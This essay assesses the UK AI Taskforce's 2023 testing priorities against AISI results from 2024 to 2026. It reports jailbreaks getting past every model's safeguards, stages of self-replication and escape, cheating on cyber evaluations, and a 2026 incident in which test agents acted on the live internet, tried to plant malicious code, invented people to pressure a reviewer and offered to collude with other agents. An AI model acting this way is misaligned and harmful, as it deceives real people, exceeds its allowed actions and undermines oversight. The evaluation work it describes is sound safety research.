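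AISI's agenda after the summit is a better test, because it should have widened if the deadline had been the main reason it was narrow. In February 2024 AISI's two streams of misuse work were chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. Disinformation did not become a third, even though AISI's published example of what models could do for a novice had been a fake persona. AISI did keep its work on societal impacts and autonomous systems, and it made safeguards testing a separate stream.

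This test isn't conclusive, since choices made in a hurry can last. AISI inherited the staff, contracts and methods that the Taskforce had assembled for November, and would naturally have kept using them. The research team's combined experience grew only from 150 years at the end of October to over 165 in February, so a shortage of expertise may still have kept the agenda narrow. There is also no earlier period without a deadline to compare with, because Sunak announced the summit 11 days before Hogarth's appointment.

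The deadline had a clearer effect on the kind of evidence the Taskforce produced. It favoured models already on sale, expert opinion, simulations and single striking cases, and made a large trial with human participants nearly impossible. This limited the biology work most, because only a trial with people could have shown whether a model helped a novice.

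## From November 2023 to 2026: what testing the chosen areas has shown

After the summit, AISI had time to measure capabilities that the Taskforce had only been able to demonstrate. By October 2026, its tests had found that AI models had become far more capable in all three areas the Taskforce had put first. The change is clearest for cyber-attacks. In biology, models now answer questions better than experts do, but a randomised trial found no sign that they helped beginners carry out laboratory work. In autonomy, some of the most worrying evidence came from an AISI test that went wrong.

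The Taskforce's choice has to be judged on what people knew in 2023, when nobody had these results, and not on whether these risks later grew.

### From a broad plan to a narrower programme

In AISI's founding paper, the UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI would evaluate models, do basic research on making AI safe, and share information among governments, companies and the public. The planned evaluations covered nearly every risk debated that autumn, including disinformation, bias, loss of privacy and declining trust in institutions.

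Three months later the programme was narrower, and its misuse work covered only chem-bio and cyber. The AI Safety Institute now put persuasion under autonomous systems, treating it as something models themselves might do rather than a way propagandists might use them. In the same week, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on society. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had recruited in October partly for that work, would collaborate in other ways so she could focus on her own projects.

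The February plan combined question sets, expert red-teaming, uplift studies and agent tests. AISI could not test every model, so it would pick those that seemed most likely to be dangerous, judging by the computing power used to train them and how easily people could access them. It kept the details of its tests secret so nobody could manipulate the results, which also meant outsiders could not check them.

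### The first published results, May 2024

AISI (2024) published its first results on 20 May. It had tested five language models that were already public, identifying them by colour instead of name. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know which models they were or whether AISI had the latest versions.

For cyber, AISI used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must solve a security problem to find a short piece of hidden text. It set 83 public exercises written for school pupils, 12 for university students and ten private ones of its own, and gave the models tools for running code. A model passed an exercise if any of its three attempts succeeded. The best models solved more than half of the school exercises but struggled with the university ones. They did about as well on the private exercises, so they probably had not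 just memorised published answers.

The chem-bio test had more than 600 private questions. Most of the models did about as well as people with a PhD or relevant work experience, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. Few experts took part. For example, only two answered each basic biology question, and three answered each advanced chemistry question. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks often differed from those of human markers on what counted as partly correct. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between the model and the humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans.

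AISI also gave some of the models software tasks to complete without help. The best two completed 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the longer ones, which could take a person up to 20 hours. They often started with a good plan and then failed to test their work or correct an early mistake.

The safeguards did worst. AISI used simple attacks of only a few steps, and every model in the published results answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not make the models much less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers may have been accurate too.

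The models of early 2024 could provide a great deal of knowledge but could do little on their own. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) compared the risk they posed to that of a more advanced, uncensored search engine, and predicted that agents might change the kind of risk by helping an attacker act as well as learn. AISI published no results on societal harms from this exercise. It announced that it was running randomised uplift studies in chemistry and biology, the measurement that had been missing in 2023.

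### How the scores changed

*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024) reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. A year later it had evaluated more than 30. AISI first published the trends in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The table shows the measures closest to the Taskforce's priorities.

| Area | Measure | Early models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Apprentice-level tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
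| Cyber | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | Up to 60% higher (2025) |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Autonomy | Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

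The dates show when the models were released, not when they were tested. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023, so it must have tested even the earliest ones in the table after that. It did not publish its replication test, RepliBench, until 2025. Hogarth's team therefore could not have seen even the results on the left-hand side of this table when it chose its priorities.

AISI also warned that the scores might understate what models can do, because it did not always build the best tools around them or give them as much computing time as they could use. But success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world.

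### Cyber: from school exercises to whole attacks

In about two years, the best models went from completing fewer than one in ten of AISI's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, which are meant for someone with one to three years of professional experience, to completing half of them. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task meant for an expert with ten or more years' experience. An expert would be expected to complete most of those tasks, so this doesn't make the model as good as an expert.

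The pace then seems to have increased. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling every year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase every year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

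The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, because the December report used tasks that a model completes half the time, while CyberScoop (2026) described the newer estimate as based on tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time. In a separate study, Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a similar trend, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

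A real attacker has to complete many steps in a row, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. At the end of 2025, models still did badly on these. One range had nine stages, and success rates were low on the second and third even when AISI tested each stage separately. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two further ranges, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven.

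Models got further on these ranges when they had more computing power. Each tenfold increase improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. A test that uses little computing power can therefore miss what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. By early May 2026, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

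This makes it possible to check the government's October 2023 forecast, in Annex B, that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. On AISI's evidence the forecast was right, because models still struggled with multi-stage attacks at the end of 2025. If completing a simulated attack counts as full automation, the forecast was right by only a matter of months, though a simulation is easier than a real company whose staff are watching for intruders. One correct forecast is also weak evidence that the probability attached to it was right, since something with a one-in-three chance of happening will fail to happen two times out of three.

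These results don't measure how much damage AI-assisted attacks have done. Defenders can use the same models, and AISI has used them to look for security weaknesses in its own research platform. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may sometimes have scored without solving the problem as intended. But the increase is so large, and so consistent across different kinds of test, that cheating probably doesn't explain all of it.

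Attackers will not have to wait long for the cyber capabilities of today's best closed models to reach models that no company can monitor. AISI found that in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Biology: better answers, no clear help in the laboratory

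Models first outperformed biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024. The experts scored only 38 per cent in biology, so a model that scored 60 per cent higher would still get about four in ten questions wrong. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts. By late 2024, models could also write detailed laboratory instructions that experts would consider workable, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

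AISI also ran a type of comparison that nobody had published in 2023. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure, some with a model and some with only the internet. According to AISI, the odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The share of people who succeeded would rise by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20 in 100 had succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54 in 100 with a model. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

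But someone with instructions for a weapon still has to make it. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped novices do laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, four who had a model completed the work (5.2 per cent of that group), compared with five who had only web search (6.6 per cent).

These results can both be right because they measure different things. AISI's expert comparisons measure the quality of an answer, and its study of novices measured the quality of a written plan. In a laboratory, a beginner also has to handle materials correctly, notice when something has gone wrong, describe the problem to the model and carry out its advice. A model that explains failed experiments better than a biologist may still be unable to help someone who hasn't noticed the failure.

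Long procedures make this worse. Suppose a novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of five steps right. The chance of completing all five is about 8 per cent. If a model raises the chance at each step to 65 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 12 per cent. Most people would still fail, and a small trial would probably miss the difference.

Hong and colleagues' result is also imprecise, since one or two more successes in either group would have changed it substantially. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to a fifth or nearly tripled them. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

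The trial is the better evidence on whether a model lets a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, and it gives no reason to think that mid-2025 models did. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from good advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models has been found.

Ministers summarised the evidence less carefully. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claimed that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. AISI had reported only that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not report results for a group without a model. The novices who used the model more may also have succeeded because they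 were more determined.

AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, but the safeguards against biological misuse were stronger than those against most other kinds. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers to harmful biological requests rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Other harmful requests were often much easier to get through. Companies had put more work into biological safeguards, perhaps partly because governments and researchers had spent so long asking about biology, though AISI's results can't show why.

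Biological design tools, the specialised systems that worried the government in October 2023, are still hard to protect. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing certain data before training effectively safeguarded openly released protein models, but that further training might undo this. It had also begun testing whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to the originals would be less useful.

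### Autonomy: new skills and an accident

Hour-long software tasks matter because an agent that can work for an hour without getting stuck has overcome the main weakness of the 2023 agents. The tasks themselves are not dangerous, but the rise from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent shows that agents were becoming able to do many kinds of work unattended, including harmful work.

RepliBench tests autonomous replication more directly. AISI split the process into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there. In summer 2025 the two best models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on 11 of the test's 20 tasks. To escape in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage without being noticed. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each stage, it would succeed about one time in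 eight. The models tested did worse at the later stages. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions and had seen none try to do so spontaneously.

AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that a model was deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. It found none that wrote of intending to do so, though a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that hid its intentions well enough.

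In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test started acting against real people and organisations. AISI had set seven models to attack simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs therefore included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

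In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused the code. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

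The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outside targets, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that the people they were contacting were real.

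AISI's report describes the institute's own mistakes at length, including that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Those admissions are hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models, which Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected. An outside review would still help, and AISI said it intended to work on one with METR (formerly ARC Evals).

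This was closer to the behaviour of Apollo's simulated trader, which had also used forbidden means to reach an assigned goal, than to the loss of control that people had feared in 2023. The agents were pursuing the task they had been given, and they did not copy themselves to escape or attack AISI's own systems. Unlike the simulated trader, they deceived real people, in a test that was not designed to provoke deception.

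The behaviour of Apollo's trader may not have been a one-off. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This situation was also artificial, so the result does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

### Societal harms after the change of name

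In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers repeated Sunak's promise that AISI would also examine bias and misinformation. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle, the Technology Secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department dealt with elsewhere. He said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

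That is broadly true of the emphasis but misleading about the history. The 2023 founding paper included bias among the evaluation priorities, and the most careful experiment the Taskforce presented at Bletchley was about biased career advice.

AISI kept doing societal research, but it stopped presenting bias as a priority and concentrated on how models influence people. A third of the 2,028 people it surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. In its experiments on political persuasion, larger models changed people's minds more, and additional training for persuasion increased the effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

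In a separate, more reassuring AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount in both groups. The participants were looking for information, however, so the study does not show what happens when somebody sets up a model to mislead users.

### Whether the choice was reasonable in 2023

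AISI found rapid improvement in every area it tested. It would probably have found improvement in fraud or persuasion too if the Taskforce had started with those, because models were getting better at most things. The results support the decision to pay attention to hacking, biology and autonomy, but they don't show that these areas deserved more attention than the ones the Taskforce passed over.

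Cyber was a good choice given what was known at the time, because the intelligence assessment supported it and it was easy to test. Later results make the choice look better still.

The evidence in 2023 was too weak to conclude that models made a biological attack easier, but it justified testing whether they did, because the possible harm was very large and nobody had measured the effect. Hong and colleagues' null result doesn't make the early testing a mistake. A fairer criticism is that the measurement took so long. AISI said in May 2024 that it was running randomised uplift studies, but by the end of 2025 it had published only a few sentences about its laboratory work with novices.

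Of the chosen areas, autonomy had the weakest evidence in 2023. The best argument for testing it so early was that good tests take years to develop. Models gained the relevant skills within about two years, so anyone who made that argument in 2023 was largely right about the skills. But the Taskforce never made it publicly, so its choice may have turned out well by luck.

Other governments came to share some of these priorities. At the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. According to Ilott and Leung, the text they negotiated named helping with chemical and biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Britain co-hosted the summit, so the agreement is not fully independent support for the Taskforce's choices.

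The choice is hardest to defend for giving fraud and child sexual abuse images no separate place in AISI's first testing programme. In October 2023, Annex B had listed both among the digital risks most likely to materialise. Donelan defended the omission by saying that the Home Office dealt with both. The Home Office could pursue the criminals, but somebody still had to test what new models would let them do. AISI got a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, only when it changed its name in February 2025, 16 months after the government analysts' warning.
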